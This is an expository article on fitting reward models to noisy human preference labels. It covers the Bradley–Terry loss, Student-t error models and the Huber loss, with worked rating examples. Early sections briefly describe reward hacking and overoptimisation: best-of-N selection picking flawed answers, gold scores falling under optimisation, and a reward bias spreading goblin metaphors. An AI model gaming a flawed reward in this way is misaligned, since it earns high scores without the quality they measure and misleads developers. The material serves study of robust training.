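# Student-t error models and the Huber loss for training reward models on noisy human preference labels

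## Reward models, preference labels and robust estimation

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's output a numerical score. Developers train it to agree with human judgements, then use its score in place of a human judge while they train another model. Some of the human judgements are mistaken, careless or extreme. Robust statistics provides methods for fitting models to such data. Two of its standard tools are the Student-t distribution, which gives large errors more probability than the normal distribution does, and the Huber loss, which limits how far one large error can move a fit. Statisticians developed both for measurements on a continuous scale, but most of the data used to train reward models record only which of two answers someone judged better.

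### What a reward model is for

The usual setting for reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that OpenAI used for its early assistants InstructGPT and ChatGPT. A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers written by people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that imitation is not enough because ideal answers are expensive to write and qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct example, whereas people can often compare two answers far more easily than they can write a perfect one. So developers collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model (the "policy") until its answers score higher. The reward model is usually a language model too. In a common design described by Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement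 Learning from Human Feedback*, a small extra layer turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and an answer into one number.

Developers do not need a learned reward model when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks capture a narrow notion of quality. Helpfulness, safety and style still depend on human judgement.

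Contractors and crowd workers supply much of that judgement. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), Anthropic describes engaging workers through data work platforms for tasks that include "preference selection". In the basic form of this work, a person sees a prompt and two answers and marks the better one. The resulting record is called a preference comparison. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public collection of these comparisons. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The person preferred the second.

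*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques as other forms of feedback alongside comparisons. Workers can rate answers from 1 to 5 or rank several at once; for InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected" and discard the strength of the preference. One advantage of comparisons, according to Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), is that people find it far easier to express a preference than to assign a calibrated score.

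### Why a few bad labels can matter

A reward model that ranks nearly every pair of answers correctly would be a good predictor, but optimising against its score can still select the answers it gets wrong. The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that one answer in a thousand has a flaw, and that the reward model scores flawed answers above all sound ones. A random answer has the flaw 0.1% of the time, the highest-scoring of sixteen has it 1.6% of the time, and the highest-scoring of a thousand has it 63% of the time, even though the reward model and its average accuracy stay the same.

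*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states that if even one poor output scores above the best output, maximising the score can lead to reward hacking, meaning high scores without the quality they are supposed to measure. Liu and colleagues warn that optimisation may also lead the policy to produce kinds of answer that were rare or absent in the comparison data. The score for a rare kind of answer may depend on only a handful of labels, so two or three mistakes among them can determine whether that score goes up or down while barely affecting overall accuracy.

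*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) made the effect measurable by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. As optimisation against a learned copy of this model went on, the gold score first rose and then fell. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the amount of data matters. They had a gold model of 70 billion parameters label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The attainable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 therefore raises the attainable gain by at most about 12%, so adding comparisons is a slow way to make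 up for labels that carry too little information. The law also held for noisy labels, but the theory assumed the kind of noise already built into the standard preference model, not the kind a careless worker produces.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a rising number of goblins and gremlins in its models' metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the signal tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problem that did not. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where the signal had never applied. OpenAI did not trace the bias to faulty human labels, so the case is evidence about how training amplifies a small reward error, whatever its origin.

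### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training needs a rule that connects scores to labels, and the standard rule follows from a simple account of how people choose. Give answer A the score s_A and answer B the score s_B. A person comparing them acts on a hidden utility, which is the score plus a random error:

U_A = s_A + e_A, U_B = s_B + e_B.

The person picks the answer with the higher total. That answer is A when s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B, or, after moving terms across, when e_B − e_A < s_A − s_B. The probability of this event is the cumulative distribution function of the error difference, e_B − e_A, evaluated at the score difference. Writing F for that function,

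P(A preferred to B) = F(s_A − s_B).

F is the link function, which turns a score difference into a probability of preference. The distribution chosen for the errors determines F.

If the errors are independent and normal, with variances σ_A² and σ_B², their difference is normal with variance σ_A² + σ_B². The link is then the cumulative normal curve Φ applied to (s_A − s_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²). *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) sets out this formula as the model of the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927; statisticians call the curve the probit link. If the error difference follows the standard logistic distribution instead, the link is the logistic function,

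P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B))),

and the result is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

The difference between the two errors is logistic whenever they are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative function is exp(−exp(−x)). *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) proves this by fixing one total and finding the probability that the other falls below it. With a = exp(s_A), b = exp(s_B) and U_A fixed at u, B's total falls below u with probability exp(−b·exp(−u)). Multiplying this by the density of U_A at u, which is a·exp(−u)·exp(−a·exp(−u)), and integrating over u gives the probability that A's total is higher. The substitution t = exp(−u) reduces the integral to that of a·exp(−(a + b)t) from zero to infinity, which is a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by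 a gives the logistic formula.

The probit and logistic curves are nearly the same in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. If both are scaled to the same variance and A's score exceeds B's by 8 on the logistic scale, a person still prefers B about once in 3,000 comparisons under logistic errors, but only about once in 190,000 under normal errors.

The "random error" can arise even when each annotator is consistent. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same formula for annotators who each judge deterministically but with their own biases. The randomness then comes from which annotator receives the pair.

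The loss takes one more step. For a given comparison, let the margin m be the model's score for the answer labelled better minus its score for the other. The margin is positive when model and label agree and negative when they disagree. The Bradley–Terry model gives the recorded label the probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)). Maximum likelihood asks for the scores that make the recorded labels jointly most probable, which amounts to minimising the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Each comparison therefore contributes

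−log[1/(1 + exp(−m))] = log(1 + exp(−m)).

At a margin of 3 this loss is about 0.05, at zero it is 0.69, and at −3 it is 3.05.

Real preference labels may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues proved that the fit then recovers the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the preference probabilities in the data, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. The probabilities in the data include labelling mistakes. If every reader prefers A to B but one label in ten is reversed, the best-fitting probability that A is preferred is 0.9, which corresponds to a score difference of log 9, or about 2.2, however much better A really is.

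### Residuals, pull and efficiency

Training on the Bradley–Terry loss minimises a sum with one term for each comparison. An M-estimator is any estimator that minimises a sum of losses over the observations. The mean and the median are the simplest examples.

The measurements 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 have a mean and a median of 13. If a typing error turns the 15 into 150, the mean jumps to 40 but the median stays at 13. This happens because the mean is the number that minimises the sum of squared residuals, while the median minimises the sum of their absolute values. A residual is an observation minus its fitted value.

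Robustness depends on the slope of the loss at each observation. The size of that slope is the observation's pull, or how strongly it moves the fit. If the loss is half the squared residual, the slope equals the residual, so with the estimate at 13, the number 150 has a pull of 137 and the number 11 has a pull of 2. The estimate settles where the upward and downward pulls cancel, which is at 40 when the data include the 150. If the loss is the absolute residual, the slope has size 1 at any distance. The median therefore settles where as many observations pull up as down, and the 150 has the same pull as the 15 did.

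The 150 is an outlier, meaning an observation that is very improbable under the fitted model. Whether a value is an outlier depends on the model, because a value that is nearly impossible under a normal distribution may be only unusual under a distribution with heavier tails.

A redescending loss restrains extreme observations more than the median does, because an observation's pull on the estimate falls back towards zero as the observation becomes more extreme. Under the mean, that pull grows without limit, and under the median it stays constant. A redescending loss would give the 150 almost no weight, which is right if it is a typing error but wrong if it is the only measurement to record something real.

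A robust estimator protects against bad data but is less precise on clean data. Suppose there are no typing errors and the measurements are normally distributed around the true value. The mean and the median both centre on that value, but the median varies more from sample to sample because it ignores the information in how far the observations lie from the centre. In large samples its variance is π/2, or about 1.57, times that of the mean, so the median needs about 157 measurements to match the precision of the mean with 100. The median's efficiency, which is the mean's variance divided by the median's, is therefore 2/π, or about 64%.

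### Four things called noise

Robust methods were developed to handle stray measurements like the 150. Writers on human labels use "noise" for these and for several other things, which need different treatment.

Sometimes the two responses are almost equally good. A worker comparing two accurate, equally readable summaries of the same article might pick one today and the other tomorrow. Either label would be honest, so there is no mistake for a robust method to correct. The hidden-utility model describes this case well, since a small error is enough to change which of two nearly equal scores is higher.

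A flipped label is a comparison recorded the wrong way round. For example, a worker reads two answers about the dose of a medicine, sees that the second recommends a dangerous amount, but carelessly clicks on the second. Close calls become rarer as the gap in quality between the answers grows, but a careless click can happen at any gap, even one as wide as this.

A rating can be extreme only if workers grade on a scale. For example, a worker grading answers from 1 to 5 might give a 1 to a complete and correct answer because it misspells a name. Lowering the grade may be defensible, but lowering it that far is out of proportion to the mistake. Of everything called noise, this is most like the 150 among the measurements, although the scale limits how extreme a rating can be.

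People can disagree about which answer is better without anyone making an error. When someone asks whether to leave a secure job for a risky one, one reader may prefer the answer that spells out the dangers and another the answer that offers encouragement, and both would choose the same way next week. Liu and colleagues describe the variation between users in PRISM as "a scientific signal rather than a nuisance". A method that discounts labels contradicted by the majority would discount minority views as well as mistaken clicks.

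A close call, a slip and a difference of taste can all produce the same record, "B is better", so a comparison by itself gives little help in telling them apart, and how often each occurs is an empirical question. A label is either A or B, so it can't be visibly far from another value, as a measurement of 150 is from 13. The only number that can be large is the margin, which comes from the model and not from the person. The margin also has no fixed unit. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) observes that binary preference probabilities determine a score gap only relative to the scale of the noise, since multiplying both by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. The errors in the hidden utilities may still have heavy tails, meaning that large errors are more common than the normal or logistic distribution allows. But the person reports only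 which total of utility and error is higher, which leaves open what "heavy tails" can mean for a one-bit label.

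## The case for Student-t errors

Heavy tails are easiest to understand when people give numerical ratings instead of choosing between answers. If four people rate an answer at about 65 out of 100 and a fifth gives it 5, a fit that assumes normal errors moves a long way towards the stray rating, just as the mean moved towards the mistyped 150. A fit that assumes Student-t errors can stay close to the other four ratings.

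### The likelihood and its pull

Suppose that each rating follows

y = f(x) + σe,

where f(x) is the prediction for item x, σ is the scale of the errors and e is a standardised error. The prediction can come from a simple average, a straight line or a neural network. The Student-t model gives e the density

p(e) = C·(1 + e²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), with C = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (√(πν)·Γ(ν/2)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and C only makes the total probability equal 1. The parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, controls how heavy the tails are. At ν = 1 the density is the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. As ν grows, the density approaches the normal. Far from the centre, the Student-t density falls like 1/|e|^(ν+1), whereas the normal density falls like exp(−e²/2).

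Martin and Mortlock (2024), in *Robust Bayesian regression in astronomy*, measure the difference by the share of errors larger than 3σ, which is about 1 in 370 for the normal distribution and 1 in 5 for the Cauchy. For a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, it is 1 in 17. The difference is greater for larger errors. An error of at least 20σ has a probability of about 1 in 3,700 when ν = 3, and less than 1 in 10^88 under the normal distribution.

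Write r = y − f(x) for the residual. One observation then adds to the log-likelihood

−log σ − ((ν+1)/2)·log(1 + r²/(νσ²)),

plus a constant. Maximising the likelihood for a given σ therefore means minimising a sum of losses that grow like the logarithm of the residual instead of its square. The slope of this loss is the pull,

(ν+1)r / (νσ² + r²).

When r is small, the r² in the denominator hardly matters and the pull grows almost in proportion to r, as it does under squared error. When r is large, r² dominates and the pull shrinks like (ν+1)/r. The derivative of the pull has the same sign as νσ² − r², so the pull rises until r = σ√ν, where it equals (ν+1)/(2σ√ν), and then falls towards zero, which makes the t loss redescending.

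With σ = 3 and ν = 3, the pull peaks at 0.38 for a residual of 5.2 points, then falls to 0.19 at 20 points and 0.07 at 60. Under normal errors the pull is r/σ², which is 6.7 at 60 points, about a hundred times as much.

### Normal errors of varying precision

The t density also describes normal errors whose precision, the reciprocal of the variance, varies from rating to rating. Each rating's precision u follows a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance 2/ν, and given u, its error e follows a normal distribution with variance 1/u. Most ratings have a u fairly close to 1, but a few have a very small u, and their errors can be very large.

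To see that this gives t errors, multiply the normal density of e, which is proportional to √u·exp(−ue²/2), by the gamma density of u, which is proportional to u^(ν/2 − 1)·exp(−νu/2). The product is proportional to

u^((ν+1)/2 − 1)·exp(−u(ν + e²)/2).

Integrating over u gives the t density, which is a constant times (ν + e²)^(−(ν+1)/2). The precision varies widely when ν is small, but when ν is very large, every u is close to 1 and the model is nearly the same as the normal model.

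Read as a function of u for a fixed e, the same product is another gamma density, with shape (ν+1)/2 and rate (ν + e²)/2. Its mean is the shape divided by the rate. With e = r/σ, the expected precision of an observation with residual r is therefore

w = (ν+1) / (ν + r²/σ²).

This number, w, is the observation's weight. It is (ν+1)/ν when the residual is zero, 1 when the residual equals σ, and close to zero when the residual is extreme. Multiplying the normal pull r/σ² by w gives the t pull, so a t fit is a weighted least-squares fit in which an observation's weight falls as the size of its residual grows.

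### Fitting by reweighting

If the precisions were known, fitting f would be ordinary weighted least squares. They are not, and they depend on the fit, which in turn depends on them. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm deals with this by alternating between the two:

1. Choose starting values for f and σ, for instance from ordinary least squares.
2. Compute every residual and, from it, every weight w.
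3. Refit f by minimising the sum of w·r², holding the weights fixed. For a single average, this gives the weighted mean.
4. If σ is unknown, set σ² to the average of w·r², using the new residuals.
5. Return to step 2 until the estimates stop changing.

No round can lower the likelihood. In *Robust Neural Network Regression for Offline and Online Learning*, Briegel and Tresp (1999) used the same scheme with a neural network as f, so step 3 trained the network on weighted squared errors. They also updated ν in every round.

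Suppose that five people rate an answer 62, 65, 66, 68 and 5, and that the last of them read the scale backwards. The mean is 53.2, lower than any of the four sound ratings. Take σ = 3 and ν = 3, start from the mean, and leave out step 4:

| Round | Estimate before | Weight of 62 | Weight of 65 | Weight of 66 | Weight of 68 | Weight of 5 | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.2 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 63.5 |
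| 2 | 63.5 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.010 | 64.8 |
| 3 | 64.8 | 1.03 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 0.97 | 0.010 | 65.1 |
| 4 | 65.1 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.02 | 0.010 | 65.2 |

In the first round, every rating looks like an outlier because they are all far from the mean. But the 5 is much further away than the rest, so it gets less weight, and the estimate moves to 63.5 before converging to about 65.2 in later rounds.

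If the bad rating is 45 instead of 5, the estimate is about 64.9, compared with 65.4 without a fifth rating. The 45 therefore shifts the estimate more than the 5 does, even though it is much closer to the truth. The t model gives some weight to a rating 20 points off, which could still be an honest low opinion, and almost none to a rating 60 points off.

The example also shows a limit of the mixture view, which treats the 5 as an imprecise rating when the rater read the scale backwards and meant 95. The t model can reduce the rating's influence to almost nothing, but recovering the rater's high opinion would require a model of the actual mistake.

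### What advocates value in the t model

Lange, Little and Taylor made the general case for t errors in 1989. They set out a maximum-likelihood framework that covered both single and multiple responses, as Ng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Robust Regression with Student's T*. The approach was attractive because it achieved robustness by changing one assumption about the errors and keeping the rest of likelihood theory. Staudenmayer, Lake and Wand (2009) give the same reason in *Robustness for general design mixed models using the t-distribution* for extending t errors to mixed models, which add random effects for groups such as patients or schools.

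Besides a robust average, a full probability model provides a prediction of how scattered new ratings will be, a way to use prior information, and a measure of the uncertainty in its estimates. In the five-ratings example, the curvature of the t log-likelihood gives the estimate of 65.2 a standard error of about 1.6. The normal model with the same σ gives an estimate of 53.2 with a standard error of 1.3, so the sound ratings' average is about nine standard errors away. Estimating σ from the data raises the normal model's standard error to 12, which is large enough that the sound ratings' average is plausible but too large to be of much use.

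The heaviness of the tails can also be learned from the data, by fitting ν along with the other parameters. When the data have no outliers, the fitted ν tends to rise and bring the model closer to the normal one, which limits the precision lost to robustness. Martin and Mortlock, who wrote a general t regression program for astronomers, found that on such data the reported uncertainties grew by about 10% at worst, with no bias. They chose the t distribution because its conclusions hold up when the assumed distribution is wrong, and they do not assume that galaxies actually scatter according to it.

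Bayesian statisticians also favour heavy tails for handling sources of information that contradict each other. Suppose earlier studies put some quantity at 0 and a new measurement puts it at 10, each with a normal error of standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule then centres the answer on 5, with a standard deviation of 0.7, although 5 is very improbable according to either source. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) call such a compromise unrealistic in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review of fifty years of work on this problem. Heavy tails typically resolve the conflict in favour of one source. If the distribution from the earlier studies has t tails with ν = 3, the most probable value becomes 9.6. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi recommend heavy-tailed priors for clinical trials because Bayes' theorem then automatically discards past data that prove irrelevant to the current trial.

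However, which source prevails depends on where the modeller puts the heavy tails. If the new measurement has t tails and the earlier studies keep normal ones, the answer is 0.4 instead of 9.6. Ratings are an easier case, because every rating can have the same t error, and four ratings that agree then outweigh one that does not.

There is some evidence that t errors help neural networks, which is what reward models are. Briegel and Tresp trained small networks on three real data sets (Boston house prices, sunspots and the Fraser River). Compared with training on squared error, t errors reduced the mean squared error on test data by 4 to 5%, even though squared-error training minimises that very measure. Briegel and Tresp also corrupted between 0.5% and 25% of the house-price training targets, and the t network did better throughout that range. But these networks had six or seven hidden units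 and predicted continuous quantities, so the results are weak evidence of how much a large reward model would gain.

### False peaks and hidden outliers

A redescending pull can make the loss harder to minimize. Squared error for an average has a single minimum, which any sensible algorithm will find. The t loss is concave where |r| > σ√ν, so the sum of several such losses can have more than one local minimum.

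For example, with σ and ν both fixed at 3, the likelihood for the five ratings has a second peak at about 7.2. The bad rating's pull is greatest, at 0.38, when the estimate is about 5 points away from it. The four sound ratings are then so far from the estimate that their combined pull is only about 0.3, so the bad rating can keep the estimate near it. Reweighting ends at this second peak if it starts anywhere between 0 and 15. Comparing the two peaks shows which is false, since the data are more than a trillion times as probable at 65.2. But an algorithm that runs once from a bad starting point finds only the peak at 7.2.

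*Asymptotic Number of Roots of Cauchy Location Likelihood Equations* (Reeds, 1985) derives how often false peaks occur when estimating the centre of a Cauchy distribution. In large samples, the number of local peaks other than the highest follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1/π, so about 27% of samples have at least one. The Cauchy is an extreme member of the Student-t family, and the problem is milder for larger values of ν.

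Estimating the scale and the centre together removes the difficulty in simple cases. *Multivariate Myriad Filters based on Parameter Estimation of Student-t Distributions* (2018) proves that the joint estimate exists and is unique for ν ≥ 1, under conditions on the data. For the Cauchy distribution, *Characterizations of the maximum likelihood estimator of the Cauchy distribution* (2021) gives an iteration that converges to the joint estimate from any starting point. In the five-ratings example with ν = 3, the joint fit raises σ to 4.6, the estimated centre becomes 65.0, and the peak near the bad rating disappears.

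Those guarantees concern the centre and spread of one set of measurements and do not extend to a neural network, whose loss can have many local minima even under squared error. Starting values matter more for a network because its predictions are poor early in training, so even sound ratings have large residuals, as in the first row of the table. One remedy is to start with least squares, which weights every observation equally, and then switch to the t likelihood, as Ng and colleagues do. But the least-squares fit can itself be badly off when the outliers are many or extreme.

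Some outliers never receive a low weight. The weights depend on residuals, and an observation with unusual inputs can pull the fit so close to itself that its residual is small. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (2020) makes this point about straight-line regression, where an observation far from the others in the x-direction does not conflict with them, so there is no conflict for the heavy tails to resolve. Reward models have the same problem with rare kinds of answer. If only one person has rated an answer of some kind, a flexible network can match that rating almost exactly, and the t model then gives the rating nearly the maximum weight even if it is wrong.

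### Partial and full rejection

Even a distant outlier with a huge residual leaves something behind when σ is unknown. Its contribution to the likelihood is (1/σ)·p(r/σ), and far out in the tail this is proportional to

(1/σ)·(σ/|r|)^(ν+1) = σ^ν / |r|^(ν+1).

For a very distant observation, |r| barely depends on the fit, so the denominator is nearly constant. The factor σ^ν remains and makes larger values of σ more plausible. Gagnon and Hayashi (2022), in *Theoretical properties of Bayesian Student-t linear regression*, proved that in the limit each outlier's only remaining influence is through this factor. They call this partial rejection.

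In the five-ratings example with ν = 3, the four sound ratings alone give σ = 1.8. As a fifth rating is added and moved further away, σ rises and levels off at 4.7. The estimate of the centre hardly moves, but its uncertainty grows. Gagnon and Hayashi measured this effect on a regression slope with 20 simulated points, including one extreme outlier. Keeping the outlier rather than deleting it increased the slope's posterior standard deviation by about 6% at ν = 1, 18% at ν = 4 and 80% at ν = 10. They conclude that values of ν around 4 are generally suitable.

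The trace also limits how many outliers the model can withstand. At convergence, step 4 of the reweighting algorithm requires the sum of w·r²/σ² over all n observations to equal n. A distant outlier contributes almost ν+1 to that sum. If the outliers alone would contribute more than n, σ must grow with them to keep the sum at n, and they then no longer look extreme. The t model can therefore withstand a share of distant outliers below about 1/(ν+1), which is 1/4 for ν = 3 and 1/11 for ν = 10. Gagnon (2025), in *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models*, checked this limit by simulation. With ν = 10 and 20 points, the fitted line resisted a single outlier, but when three points moved away together, the slope followed them much as it did under normal errors.

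Rejecting outliers completely requires tails heavier than the t distribution's. If the density fell like 1/|e|, the factors of σ would cancel and a distant outlier would have no influence. The total probability would then be infinite, but dividing by a suitable power of log|e| makes it finite. The log-Pareto-tailed normal distribution has tails of this form on either side of an exact normal curve. Gagnon recommends such models because distant outliers have no effect on their conclusions, provided that outliers make up no more than half of the data. However, the density has a kink where the tails begin, which can slow the usual sampling algorithms, and it lacks the t distribution's convenient normal-mixture form. Gagnon also notes that the t model with ν = 4 is sometimes about as robust.

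Fully rejecting outliers in the limit also doesn't guarantee that a model handles them well at ordinary distances. Gagnon and Desgagné (2024), in *On a fundamental difference between Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness*, fitted a line to data on how quickly rats crossed a box after different numbers of electric shocks. Several outliers visibly pulled the log-Pareto-tailed fit away from the majority of the points, while t models with ν near 1 stayed close to the majority, despite their lighter tails. Tukey's biweight, an M-estimator that gives zero weight to any residual beyond a fixed multiple of σ, also stayed close to the majority. In a second example, on insurance claims, the biweight was again less affected by the outliers than the log-Pareto-tailed model.

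The biweight achieves this by giving up a proper probability distribution for the errors, which the t model's advocates most wanted to keep. Its loss is flat beyond the cut-off, so the corresponding density stays at a positive constant there and cannot integrate to 1. Gagnon and Desgagné suggest accepting such improper models and pairing them with a proper prior, which still yields uncertainty estimates for the parameters. This approach does not directly yield predictions for new data, because the model no longer assigns them probabilities.

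## The case for the Huber loss

Unlike the redescending Student-t loss, the Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, only stops the pull from growing. For a residual r and a scale σ, write z = r/σ. The loss is

ρ(z) = z²/2 when |z| ≤ k, and ρ(z) = k|z| − k²/2 when |z| > k.

Here k is the Huber threshold, and with the constant −k²/2 the two pieces meet at the same height and slope. Differentiating with respect to z gives a pull of z up to the threshold and k beyond it. Dividing by σ gives the pull per rating point. With σ = 3 and k = 1.345, this pull rises to 0.45 at a residual of 4 points and stays there. At 60 points, the t pull (ν = 3) has dropped to 0.07 and the normal pull has reached 6.7.

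The Huber estimate of a centre approaches the mean as k grows and the median as k shrinks to zero. Fox and Weisberg (2018) explain in *Robust Regression in R* that the fit works by reweighting. An observation has a weight of 1 inside the threshold and k/|z| outside it, so outside the threshold the weight times the size of the residual stays constant.

### The worst case and its density

Huber derived the loss from a worst-case problem. In this problem, a share 1 − α of the errors are standard normal, and the remaining share α come from an unknown distribution, known only to be symmetric around zero. The goal is to find the estimator of the centre with the smallest worst-case variance over all such distributions.

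In large samples, an M-estimator with pull ψ has variance V/n, where

V = E[ψ(z)²] / (E[ψ′(z)])².

The numerator is large when individual observations pull strongly on the estimate. The denominator is large when the total pull changes quickly as the estimate moves, which keeps the estimate stable. Under the Huber loss, a bad observation increases V most when it lies beyond the threshold, where ψ² is at its maximum, k², and ψ′ is zero. V is therefore highest when all the contamination lies beyond the threshold, regardless of how far.

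Huber then found a density under which no other estimator can do better:

f(z) = (1 − α)/√(2π) · exp(−ρ(z)).

Inside the threshold, f is the normal density multiplied by 1 − α. Outside, it falls like exp(−k|z|), more slowly than the normal density, and the excess over the scaled normal density is the contamination. Minimising the Huber loss is maximum likelihood estimation for f, which has the smallest possible asymptotic variance when f is the true density. Any other M-estimator therefore has at least as large a variance under f, and so also in its own worst case.

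The density has to integrate to 1, which links the threshold to the share of contamination:

2φ(k)/k − 2Φ(−k) = α/(1 − α),

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative function. A threshold of 1.345 is optimal when α is about 5.8%. The worst-case V is then 1.29, on a scale where the mean has a V of 1 on clean data. The median's worst case is 1.77, and the mean's has no upper limit.

A Huber fit therefore corresponds to a model of the errors, as a t fit does, but the two models have different tails. Under f with k = 1.345, about 1 error in 41 is larger than 3σ and 1 in 350 billion is larger than 20σ. For the t distribution with ν = 3, the figures are 1 in 17 and 1 in 3,700. The least favourable density has much lighter tails than Huber had expected, because very distant errors are easy to recognise and discount, whereas errors a few σ out are hard to tell from ordinary ones.

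The guarantee covers every symmetric contamination, so f need not be the true density. Symmetry is a stronger assumption for ratings. Raters who read the scale backwards give good answers low scores, so their errors on those answers are all negative. If a tenth of the ratings are far too low, the Huber estimate with k = 1.345 converges to about 0.18σ below the true centre as the number of ratings grows. The median converges to 0.14σ below it, which is the smallest possible worst-case bias. A t fit with a known σ has almost no bias when the false ratings are far enough away.

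### The threshold and the scale

The usual choice, k = 1.345, is based on the estimate's efficiency on clean data. Under normal errors, the efficiency of the Huber estimate relative to the mean is the reciprocal of V. At k = 1.345, the normal distribution has 82.1% of its probability inside the threshold, and the average of ψ² is 0.710. The efficiency is therefore 0.821²/0.710, or 95%, so the Huber estimate needs about 105 measurements to match the precision of the mean with 100. Ng and colleagues trace this convention to Holland and Welsch in 1977. Lowering k to 1 reduces the efficiency to 90%, and raising it to 2 increases it to 99%. Even on clean data, nearly 18% of observations lie beyond the threshold of 1.345, where their pull on the estimate is capped.

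Because k is in units of σ, using the Huber loss requires an estimate of σ, which outliers can distort too. The ratings 62, 65, 66, 68 and 5 have a standard deviation of 27, mostly because of the 5. A threshold of 1.345 standard deviations would be 36 points, and the Huber estimate would be 56.2, only 3 points closer to the other four ratings than the mean is.

Fox and Weisberg describe a common remedy, which is to divide the median absolute residual by 0.6745, since half of all normal errors lie within 0.6745σ of zero. The absolute residuals from the median rating of 65 are 3, 0, 1, 3 and 60. Their median is 3, which gives σ = 4.4 and a Huber estimate of 63.8. Changing the rating of 5 to 45 does not change σ. In regression, the residuals depend on a fit, so estimating the scale requires a reasonable initial fit. Mizera and Müller (1999), in *Breakdown Points and Variation Exponents of Robust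 M-Estimators in Linear Models*, note that a suitable robust scale may be harder to find in regression than when estimating a single centre.

### The five ratings again

With σ fixed at 3, as in the t example, the threshold is 4.035 points. The table compares the estimates for different values of the fifth rating, with k = 1.345 and ν = 3:

| Fifth rating | Mean | Huber estimate | t estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
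| None | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.4 |
| 58 | 63.8 | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| 45 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 64.9 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 64.2 | 65.2 |

The four sound ratings lie within the threshold, so the estimate moves down from their average until their residuals add up to 4.035, which balances the capped residual of the fifth rating. The shift is 4.035/4, or about 1 point. Any fifth rating below 60.2 has the same effect.

If the 5 is a mistake, the t fit is better because it removes most of that 1-point error. If the 5 is an honest opinion, the Huber fit has the advantage that a rater can't lose influence by disliking the answer more. Several such opinions also add up under the Huber fit. With three raters at 5 and the same four near 65, the Huber estimate falls to 61.5 and the t estimate is still 64.9, but you can't tell from either one that the raters were split.

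### One minimum and few assumptions

Advocates of the Huber loss value its convexity. The pull never decreases as the residual grows, so the loss either curves upwards or runs straight. If the predictions are linear in the parameters, the total loss is also convex, and every local minimum is a global one. The t loss is not convex, as Sudderth (2011) points out in the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning*. This is why the five-ratings example has a false peak near 7. The Huber loss has no such peak, because each of the four sound ratings still pulls at full strength from 60 points away.

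The Huber loss can reach its minimum over a range of estimates. If the only two ratings are 5 and 65, their capped pulls cancel at every estimate between about 9 and 61, so the loss is flat over that range. The t likelihood instead has two equally high peaks, one near each rating.

Some algorithms also require a convex loss. Patterson, Liao and White (2022), in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions*, used the Huber loss to train predictions of future reward in reinforcement learning. Their method rewrites the loss in a form that requires convexity, and they rejected Tukey's biweight because it was unclear how to optimise it. In one small test problem where a linear model could not represent the true values, the squared-error solution was about twenty times worse than the Huber solution. On two simple random walks, squared error was slightly better. The large errors in these problems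 came mainly from the model's limited capacity, so the results are weak evidence about how the Huber loss handles mistaken human ratings.

The Huber loss keeps its guarantee of a global minimum if we train only a linear output layer on a frozen network, but not if we train the whole network, because the predictions are then no longer linear in the parameters. The Huber loss is still convex in each prediction, so an accurate rating with a large residual early in training still has the maximum gradient with respect to the prediction, whereas under the t loss that gradient may be very small.

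The other main argument is that Huber regression can work without any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. In *Adaptive Huber Regression*, Sun, Zhou and Fan (2017) estimate how the mean response depends on the inputs when the errors may be both heavy-tailed and asymmetric. When the errors are asymmetric, a fixed k biases the estimate of the mean. Suppose nine raters in ten honestly give an answer 70 and the tenth honestly gives it 20. The mean is 65, but the Huber estimate with a threshold of 4.035 points is 69.6, however many raters there are. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but gives extreme observations more influence.

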